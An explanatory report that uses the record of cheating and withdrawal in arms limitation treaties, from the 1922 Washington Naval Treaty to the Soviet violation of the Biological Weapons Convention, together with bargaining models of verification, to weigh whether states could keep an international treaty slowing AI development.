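# Cheating and Withdrawal in Arms Limitation Treaties as Evidence for AI Restraint

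## How arms limitation treaties bind states, and how states leave them

An arms limitation treaty is an agreement between states that caps or bans a class of weapon, or an activity needed to make it. Over the past century rival powers have signed such treaties on battleships, missile defences, nuclear missiles and biological weapons. Some lasted for decades, while others ended after a party cheated or left. Researchers now propose that states limit the development of artificial intelligence by treaty, and both supporters and opponents of the idea cite what happened to the earlier agreements.

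### What the treaties limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of warships held by the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), the official British text, gives the caps on capital ships, the largest warships of the day. The United States and the British Empire could each keep up to 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. The three largest naval powers also agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

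Location mattered even more in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each side two defended areas with at most 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of its country's territory and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country might guide a nationwide defence.

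The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has well over a hundred parties, bans a whole class of weapon.

The form of a limit affects how easily others can check it. A satellite photograph can show which way a radar faces. A missile's range is harder to establish because the missile may never fly its full distance in a test.

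### Why rivals sign

*The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts governments' reasons for signing into disarmament, stability and advantage, and a government may have several at once. Those who seek disarmament want fewer weapons and weaker military lobbies. Those who seek stability want to restrict weapons that reward striking first. Those who seek advantage want to restrict a rival more than themselves, and the paper's examples include the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan. A state that signed for advantage, or that accepted a worse deal than its rivals, has a reason to reconsider once the balance of power shifts.

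Sokov (2025) argues in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* that rivals can conclude a treaty without trusting each other, and that distrust is the reason to want a binding agreement that each side can verify.

Some treaties also require very little. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, point out that several US–Soviet agreements set limits that mostly matched the forces the two sides would probably have built anyway. Both governments had doubts about missile defence before they signed the ABM Treaty, and the US Senate had nearly cut off its funding. The INF Treaty and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), by contrast, required deep cuts. Compliance with a treaty that requires little is therefore weak evidence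 that states will obey a more demanding one.

### Four kinds of defection

Defection is the umbrella word here for breaking a treaty and for leaving it. It covers four kinds of conduct:

- Secret violation: the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted.
- Open or disputed violation: in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia, and insisted that the ABM Treaty allowed it.
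- Lawful withdrawal: the United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty and left on 13 June 2002, the dates recorded in Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.
- Expiry or suspension: Russia suspended its part in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, in 2023, and the treaty ran out in February 2026.

The distinction matters for prediction because each kind of defection has its own causes and remedies. Better monitoring can deter secret cheating by raising the chance that others will find out. It does not stop a government from openly withdrawing. In that case, the other parties need time to respond and an estimate of how quickly the departing state could build what the treaty had banned. Disputed violations often result from vague treaty language, to which Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early US–Soviet complaints. When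 a treaty is due to expire, all parties know the date years ahead and can prepare for it.

Confusing violations with lawful withdrawal also distorts the argument over AI. The ABM Treaty ended through lawful withdrawal, so its end does not support a sceptic's claim that states cheat. An optimist who counts only proven violations leaves out the treaties that ended because a party legally withdrew.

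Some cases do not fit into a single category. In the 2000s Russia put several warheads on an existing type of missile and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf judge that this would normally have violated START, but the United States chose not to object, and the two governments agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would mark the difference. Whether an act is recorded as a violation therefore depends partly on whether another party chooses to object. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties, including the United States, do not accept that it left lawfully.

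Suspension is the most awkward category. The Washington Treaty let a party suspend most of its obligations during a war, but the ABM Treaty had no such article. The United States suspended its compliance with the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, six months before its withdrawal took effect, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*. A government that suspends when it gives notice no longer treats the limits as binding during the notice period, which makes that period much less valuable to the other side.

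### How parties check compliance

Under the US–Soviet treaties no independent body ruled on who was complying. Each government collected its own evidence and reached its own verdict.

Much of that evidence came from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. This is unilateral monitoring, which needs no help from the country being observed. The ABM Treaty relied on it almost entirely. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them.

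Cooperative monitoring depends on access that the other side grants. Under the Washington Treaty, each navy had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship and how large the ship would be, but foreign inspectors had no right to measure it. The INF Treaty went much further. Its text, in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, required updated data on missiles and bases every six months. It also allowed each side to inspect the other's missile sites 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and ten times a year for five more, or 185 times in all. Each side could also permanently monitor the gates of one missile plant on the other's territory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors carried radiation detectors that told one type of missile from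 another by its neutrons.

Such access can also expose secrets that the other side could exploit, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. It can expire, too. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, so the United States had only national technical means when it came to suspect that a new Russian missile violated the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had routine inspections.

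When one side saw something suspicious, it could raise the matter in a consultative commission, a standing forum of representatives from both governments. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission could not impose sanctions, but it kept the two governments talking when other diplomacy broke down. Most of its work, and that of its successors, was technical. A commission helps only if governments use it, and Sokov counts the neglect of the INF Treaty's commission among the reasons that treaty collapsed.

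Negotiators wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation early enough to offset it. They did not aim for certainty, and verification did not provide it. Paul Nitze, a veteran US negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of catching such violations in time. Whether a treaty meets this standard depends on two delays. The detection lag runs from the start of the forbidden activity to a confident finding by another party. The response lag runs from that finding until the violator stops or the treaty ends. Even accurate monitoring is not enough if a violator can gain a decisive lead before both delays have passed.

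### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

A withdrawal clause is the treaty article that sets out when and how a party may leave. It usually includes a notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and no longer being bound by the treaty. The clauses vary a good deal among the four treaties discussed so far.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Must the leaver give a reason? | Effect on the other parties |
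|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until someone gives notice | Two years | No | The treaty ends for all five |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | Yes, "extraordinary events" | The bilateral limits end |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | Six months | Yes, "extraordinary events" | The bilateral limits end |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Yes, "extraordinary events" | The others remain bound |

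A party may leave the ABM or INF Treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". This condition is looser than it looks, because the departing party alone judges whether it has been met. That party must state its reasons, which hurts it politically, but the other side has no power to reject them. The convention on biological weapons has similar wording, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office. A party leaving that convention must also explain its reasons to the Security Council. No state has ever left it, and the Soviet Union violated it while remaining a party.

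Japan did not have to explain its decision when it gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Treaty. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected the move, but the notice still gave the other four powers two years to plan.

A notice period gives more protection when the banned weapon takes longer to build. The Washington Treaty allowed about three years to build a capital ship, since a navy could lay the keel of a replacement 17 years after completing the old ship and swap the two at 20. Withdrawal required two years' notice, so a power that kept to the limits until the notice expired would not have its first oversized battleship until about five years after giving notice.

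Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI and recommends four months' notice, because the fastest builders have finished a large data centre in about that time. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared. One draft AI treaty would require a year's notice.

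### AI slowdown agreements and the use of the treaty record

An AI slowdown agreement is an agreement between states to cap, pace or pause the development of the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists, but the draft with the one-year notice period, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a worked example. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute, or processing power, that anyone may use to train a model, and track specialised chips to check compliance. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these steps include no verification or enforcement and are not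 arms control. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made that month, but these are company pledges and bind no government.

There is no AI treaty to study, so people turn to older arms treaties, which raise the same central worry about whether the other side is constrained. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats checking by other countries, rather than trust, as central to whether an agreement could work. Finke sees a particular likeness to AI in the Washington and ABM treaties, which restricted weapons that nobody had yet built.

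The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is imperfect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* stresses that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, whereas no comparable test reveals in advance what harm an AI system might do. This objection applies more to rules about what a model can do than to a cap on compute, because inspectors can physically count chips and data centres.

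For each case, the following chapters examine why the state defected, how the other parties found out and how long that took, and what the consequences were for the treaty and the state.

Formal models of bargaining can show when a state would gain by cheating, given certain assumptions about costs and the chance of detection, but they cannot show how often real governments face those conditions. Case histories can show motives and the order of events, sometimes from the defecting state's own papers, though the surviving record is uneven. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that historians have few Soviet documents, and Podvig and Woolf describe their three cases as illustrations that leave out Moscow's complaints against Washington. Case histories also omit any violations that were never discovered.

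Comparisons across many treaties come closest to giving a rate of defection, but states choose which treaties to sign. If governments mostly sign limits they already intended to respect, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of how they would behave under a limit that went against their interests.

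## What bargaining theory says about when cheating pays

Arming is expensive, and rivals could in principle negotiate the same division of territory and influence without it. Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016, or $2.7 trillion. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments so seldom agree to save that money. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. They consider this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing the other side to inspect. Their model therefore centres on what a state risks by allowing inspection.

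### The players and the order of moves

The model has two states. State B can arm, and state A monitors B. They bargain over a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period, and the game runs over many short periods. Each period goes as follows:

1. A either acts against B or offers a division of the disputed issues. Acting means any costly step that preserves A's power, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. It ends the game.
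2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms, which A cannot directly observe. The investment may succeed or fail in that period. Success becomes known at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining.
4. If B has not yet succeeded, the next period begins with a signal about whether it invested.

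The signal can miss cheating but never gives a false alarm, so B is never accused of cheating when it complies. According to Coe and Vaynman, a modest rate of false alarms would leave the results much the same. A high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because B might be punished even if it complied.

Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms build-up. B also keeps inspectors out so that A learns nothing it could use in a conflict, as the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman explains. B is not trying to hide its arming, which A already expects.

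### When a deal works without inspections

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes B better offers in return. If A detects cheating, the deal ends and both states go back to behaving as they would have without one. Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so that A must rely on its national technical means and its spies. Such a "closed" deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

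| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Patience: the value today of a payoff of 1 next period |
| λ | The chance that B's investment in arms succeeds within one period |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded |
| S | The surplus: how much more the deal is worth to both sides together than no deal |
| k | The cost to B of investing in arms for one period |
| W | B's payoff once it has armed |
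| V | B's payoff when A punishes it |

S, W and V are sums of payoffs over all future periods. The right side of the inequality is B's temptation to cheat, the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. A can offer B at most S for complying, because A would do better without the deal if it had to give more. B forfeits that reward if it succeeds in arming, since success reveals the cheating, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. B therefore loses the reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ).

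The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the inequality and describe no real weapon. If δ is 0.9, S is 2, k is 0.05, W − V is 4 and λ is 0.1, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.31. The left side is 0.9 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.18 + 1.62τ. For the left side to reach 0.31, τ must be at least 0.08, so A needs about an 8% chance of detecting cheating in each period.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | B's temptation | Least detection chance per period (τ) |
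|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 94% |

A needs better monitoring when arming is faster. When λ triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the detection chance that A needs rises nearly fivefold.

The 8% in the first row can be enough to deter B, even though a state that kept investing against those odds would finish arming before A caught it about 58% of the time. B already receives up to 2 from the deal and gives this up whether it succeeds or fails, so its net gain from success is 2 rather than 4, and its loss if A catches it is also 2. It also loses k every time it tries.

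The table holds S and V fixed to isolate the effect of λ. In the full model both can change with λ, because a state that can arm quickly may also do better without a deal. The percentages therefore illustrate the inequality and are not forecasts from the model.

The theory implies that a state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer watching than a beginner, because its secret programme would probably succeed sooner. It also implies that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Dual-use technology lowers τ because A cannot easily tell a forbidden activity from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military effect, because warships are large and don't resemble anything in civilian use.

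A patient state cares more about the future benefits it would lose by cheating, which helps to enforce a deal. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that patience also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect to live with an agreement for a long time. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this haggling because A makes one offer per period, which B can only accept or reject.

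Governments may never start negotiating a deal, even one that satisfies the inequality. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders who seem eager for a treaty invite the other side to demand political concessions in exchange. Russian officials who favour arms control, for instance, must overcome colleagues who want to save it as a bargaining chip over Ukraine.

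### How inspections create the transparency–security trade-off

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors or handing over data. This "open" deal must meet the same condition as before with the higher τ, although the punishment may now be harsher because A can strike while B is exposed. It must also meet a second condition:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

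W_A is A's payoff from a conflict it starts while B is open to monitoring. V here is B's payoff without a deal. The right side is the total value of the disputed issues over all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

The left side is the sum of what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. A could use its inspectors' findings to attack B or to arm against it more effectively. B could expel the inspectors and then arm in plain view. If these two options together are worth more than everything there is to divide, no offer can keep both states in the deal.

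To extend the earlier illustration to this condition, let W be 7 and V be 3, which keeps the gap of 4. The condition then holds as long as W_A stays below about 6.7 if λ is 0.1, or below about 5.9 if λ is 0.3. Faster arming therefore tightens both conditions, so A needs more information about B while B can safely reveal less.

Coe and Vaynman describe a transparency–security trade-off. State A needs a minimum level of openness from state B to trust that B is complying, but above some maximum level, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An open deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. A cannot solve the problem by promising not to exploit the information, because B has no way to enforce that promise once A has the information.

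The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors check a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) by visiting reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few in number and work slowly. A ban on turning that material into weapons is much harder to check because the work is small-scale and quick, resembles the testing of conventional explosives, and could happen at many military bases.

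A country's willingness to accept inspections also depends on what else inspectors would see. A country with a free press and privately owned civilian plants has less to lose from a visit than one whose army runs the plants and protects the regime. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran fits this pattern. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics saw this as a gap in verification. On Coe and Vaynman's account, Iran might have refused any deal that closed it, since access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

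Governments recognised the problem long before anyone modelled it. A CIA report of 1951 warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though the agency saw no way other than inspection to assure Soviet compliance.

States have ways to reduce the trade-off. Better satellites can make inspections unnecessary. A narrowly designed sensor can identify a banned missile without revealing much about permitted ones, and negotiators arranged for such a sensor in the INF Treaty. The two states could also employ a neutral inspector that reports only whether each is complying, but this works only if both trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out.

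### Why a deal is always possible without the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however great B's temptation to cheat. This holds even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A would respond slowly and badly.

The argument compares cheating under a deal with having no deal. With perfect monitoring, A learns of the cheating at once and can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. A is militarily no worse off, and while the deal lasted both states saved the cost of an arms race. Because both strictly gain, the monitoring does not have to be perfect. A fast or decisive weapon is therefore an obstacle only when the monitoring it requires would reveal too much.

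This result depends on demanding assumptions. One is that each period is short, so the chance of arming successfully within it is small. If λ is 0.6 in the illustration, B's temptation is 2.11, but the most it can lose, even if A is certain to detect the attempt, is 1.8, so no amount of monitoring would be enough to deter B. The proof does not cover a weapon that B could finish before A had received and acted on the first report.

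The argument also assumes that A can respond as well under the deal as it could without one. If the treaty led A to close factories or lose engineers, A would take longer to respond. A would then be worse off after B cheated than if it had never signed.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker with known preferences. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, instead describe the US position in an arms control negotiation as the result of bargaining among the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and others, each divided within itself. They think the Soviet process was broadly similar. An official or a military service may gain from a violation that leaves the country as a whole worse off, so W for the people who decide may differ from W for the state.

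Everything in the model except B's decision to invest is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and knows that the other knows them. Real governments often guess wrong about each other. In Coe and Vaynman's own case of Iraq, Washington mostly read Saddam Hussein's resistance to inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, when he resisted because he feared for his regime. A could therefore reject a workable deal because it misjudged why B wanted privacy.

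*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models a game in which neither player knows the other's propensity to arm. Nearly all players most prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. Each player knows that the other could be one of the few who would arm regardless. Fear of facing such a player can push a peaceful state to arm first, even though neither state wanted an arms race.

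The model also has a public signal, which both states see. Actual evidence of cheating is often secret intelligence, so A might know of a violation but be unable to confront B about it without showing B how to hide the next one better.

The model's restriction to two players is its most serious limit for treaties with many parties or with rivals outside them. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman lets both states arm and monitor each other, with similar results, though the surplus from the deal must then outweigh both states' temptation to cheat. Even this version has no third country that arms outside the deal. Such a country could make the deal worth less to A and B each year, even if both complied perfectly. The model's signal and punishment would not help, because neither state would have cheated.

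Finally, the model leaves out the cost to the civilian economy. States could make some military limits easier to check by also restricting civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman imagine a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made interwar limits on mechanised armies easy to verify. The economic cost would have been absurd, but restricting other dual-use technologies could be worth the cost. Coe and Vaynman leave such deals to further research.

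### Earlier work on mistaken signals and punishment

Political scientists studied faulty monitoring well before Coe and Vaynman. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) considers poor intelligence alongside deliberate misrepresentation, problems of interpretation and a government's imperfect control over its own forces. A state may appear hostile because its rival misread a harmless act, or because a subordinate did something its leaders did not want.

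Two of the same researchers, Downs and Rocke (1987), then simulated arms races with tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence its rival's policy through its own behaviour rather than through diplomacy. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, one state slows its build-up as a gesture and waits for a response. The rival may match the change, carry on building regardless, or reciprocate cautiously with a smaller gesture. The simulation includes biased perception, and Downs and Rocke note that a bias larger than the one they chose would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

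Negotiated treaties reduce this confusion by stating what counts as cooperation, but they do not remove it. If A punishes every suspicious signal, it will sometimes destroy a deal that B was keeping, but if it waits for certainty, B has longer to arm. Coe and Vaynman avoid this dilemma because their signal never gives a false alarm. They criticize the earlier research for taking imperfect monitoring for granted and not explaining why states refuse the access that would improve it.

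Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, add that deeper agreements need stronger punishment. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time. A 5% cut needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Even a threat to end cooperation for good supports a cut of no more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as cuts deepen. The figures are specific to this example, but the reasoning also applies to arms treaties, so a treaty that requires little can survive with weak enforcement.

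### Whether states cheat on purpose

In all these models, a violation is a choice. Chayes and Chayes, a law professor and a former US Air Force official, think deliberate violations are rare and name three other causes of violations.

Ambiguity matters most in arms control. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the ABM Treaty. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against its own detailed rules and approved it. But the rules were secret, and the Soviet Union had never agreed to them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

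A state may also lack the means to comply. After the Soviet Union broke up, some successor states may not have had the money or expertise to destroy weapons as START required. Finally, a treaty that calls for large changes takes years to carry out, so anyone who checks too early can mistake slow progress for a breach.

On this view, clarifying the text, settling disputes through consultation and helping parties that cannot comply by themselves are better remedies than punishment. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which most drivers exceed by a little without making the roads unworkable. They care whether violations stay at a level the other parties can accept. They acknowledge that the general tendency of states to comply is an assumption, and that nobody can establish it statistically.

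Downs and colleagues reply that good compliance may only reflect undemanding treaties. They imagine a school district that cut its orchestras' rehearsals, but whose orchestras make about as few mistakes in concert as those of a rival district that kept supporting music. Rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. They find that arms control treaties have often been similarly undemanding. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

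They also argue that violations are better evidence than compliance rates. States avoid signing treaties they expect others to break, so compliance rates come from a biased sample, but the violations that do occur show where states face pressure to cheat. They find deliberate breaches of the interwar naval treaties that vague wording cannot explain.

The INF Treaty and START weaken the argument of Downs and colleagues, because both required deep cuts and had no formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit this, but suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system makes the cuts look deeper than they were, since a changed Soviet Union might have reduced its forces anyway. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and they use it to set aside the cases that most favour their opponents.

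Downs and colleagues are more persuasive about a treaty that would stop states from building something they badly want, because few past treaties have demanded as much. Chayes and Chayes are more useful on how such a treaty would work from day to day. Unclear rules would produce many disputes, and a party that treated each one as deliberate cheating could wreck a deal that the other side meant to keep.

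### What the case histories can test

These theories lead to predictions that historical cases could contradict:

- **Monitoring from outside:** States should agree to limits without inspections when they can detect cheating for themselves. Coe and Vaynman point to a US–Soviet proposal to freeze nuclear forces, which failed in 1964, and to the similar talks that succeeded in 1972 after satellites had improved. Interwar limits on battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, also fit.
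- **Inspections:** When outside monitoring is too weak, states should accept inspectors only if the visits expose few other secrets. A change in inspection methods should be able to rescue a failed negotiation.
- **Timing:** Cheating should become more attractive when a state can arm faster, when the banned weapon becomes more valuable or when the other side's intelligence gets worse.
- **Open defection:** A state that fears what its rival has learned from inspections should shut the inspectors out before it starts to arm.
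- **Intent:** A deliberate violator should hide its work and seek a real military advantage. If vague wording or incapacity is to blame, the conduct should be easier to see, and clearer rules or practical help should end it.

The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to explain with this model. Small laboratories with civilian uses are hard to monitor from outside, and the convention has no routine inspections. The model implies that no such deal should exist if states were seriously tempted by biological weapons, yet well over a hundred states have joined. Most of them may have seen little military value in the weapons, which would make W − V small. A state that did value them could sign, keep its laboratories running and expect to go undetected.

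## The Soviet biological weapons programme under the 1972 convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. At about the same time, its leaders approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme violated the convention from the time the treaty took effect in 1975 until at least 1992. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, describes this as the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms control treaty made since the Second World War.

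### How the convention lost its inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up its own weapons, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which earlier negotiations had always combined with chemical weapons. Moscow opposed the British idea at first but changed its position in 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement to the US Congress.

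The two superpowers then negotiated the final text. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, they removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. The Soviet Union would not consider inspections on its territory until 1986.

Both deletions made cheating harder to prove. Without inspections, each party had to rely on its national technical means and its spies. Because the convention did not ban research, a laboratory could lawfully study dangerous microbes, so evidence of such work did not establish a violation. The convention also lets parties keep biological agents for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same laboratory may be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend.

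Accounts differ slightly on when the Soviet leadership decided to expand the programme, but all place the decision before the convention took effect, so the violation was not a later change of mind. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion at the very end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describes a secret 1971 decree that began the modern programme and another in 1973 that created its main organisation. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* mentions only the 1973 decree.

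### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had held back Soviet biology for decades by backing the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. The new programme was meant to catch up with Western biotechnology.

The programme's main organisation was Biopreparat, officially a civilian association of pharmaceutical and biotechnology enterprises. It formally reported to a civilian ministry, but according to Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Many of its plants also made medicines and veterinary products, some for export. The cover story was therefore partly true, and a visitor who saw a plant making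 medicine could not rule out that it also did weapons work.

The organisers hid the programme from most of their own staff as well. Smithson describes four levels of clearance. New recruits thought they were doing ordinary research on disease. At the second level, staff were told that the work was for defence against an American programme. At the third they learned that it was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons. At one large institute with about 4,200 employees, only some 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive.

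| Part of the programme | Sites | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Just under 40 | 30,000 (Smithson); 30,000 to 40,000 (NTI) |
| Defence Ministry | About a dozen | 15,000 |
| Agriculture Ministry | Six | 10,000 |
| Whole programme | 40 to 50 (Smithson) | About 65,000 |

The staff figures add up to 65,000 only with the top of NTI's range for Biopreparat, and to 55,000 with Smithson's figure. The number of sites depends on which facilities are counted, since some Biopreparat plants did no weapons work and several health and academic institutes contributed only research. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover.

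Many of these numbers come from one man, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992 and published a memoir in 1999. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he exaggerated how much the programme produced. Western visitors later found very large production capacity at the plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. This supports his account of how much the programme could have produced in wartime, but not his account of its actual output.

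Alibek's memoir also does not always match the documents. Smithson follows it in reporting that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for new biological weapons in the winter of 1987. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) draws on internal Soviet papers and considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear.

### Why the Soviet leadership did it

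The documents that would settle the question of motive are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that Russia has declassified no documents from the period about the offensive programme, and that the officers who ran it have mentioned it only to deny it. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. The internal papers that Hoffman published date from 1989 and 1990 and discuss how to hide the programme, but do not explain why it began.

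The best-supported explanation is institutional. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically well-connected biochemist, wanted money to bring modern genetics to the Soviet Union. The party had little interest in funding medicines but would fund weapons. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that national defence required biological weapons based on the new methods. His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, head of the existing programme, who needed an argument against colleagues who thought biological weapons useless in the nuclear age.

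Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. The evidence about his memorandum is weaker, because it comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989 and had only heard about it from friends. The present head of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who is not a defector, has also credited him with persuading the leadership and has named three secret decrees that followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. However, he called the purpose "biosecurity" and did not admit that the work was offensive.

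Another explanation is that Soviet leaders believed the United States was cheating. Every former scientist the two historians interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB made this claim. The Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972 and complained that his tour had been superficial. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding.

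American intelligence had encouraged the belief. From about 1965 until mid-1971, it used double agents to pass false information about American weapons to Moscow. One of them, Dmitri Polyakov, was a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, the false reports included the claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the deception backfired. According to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe the disinformation may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

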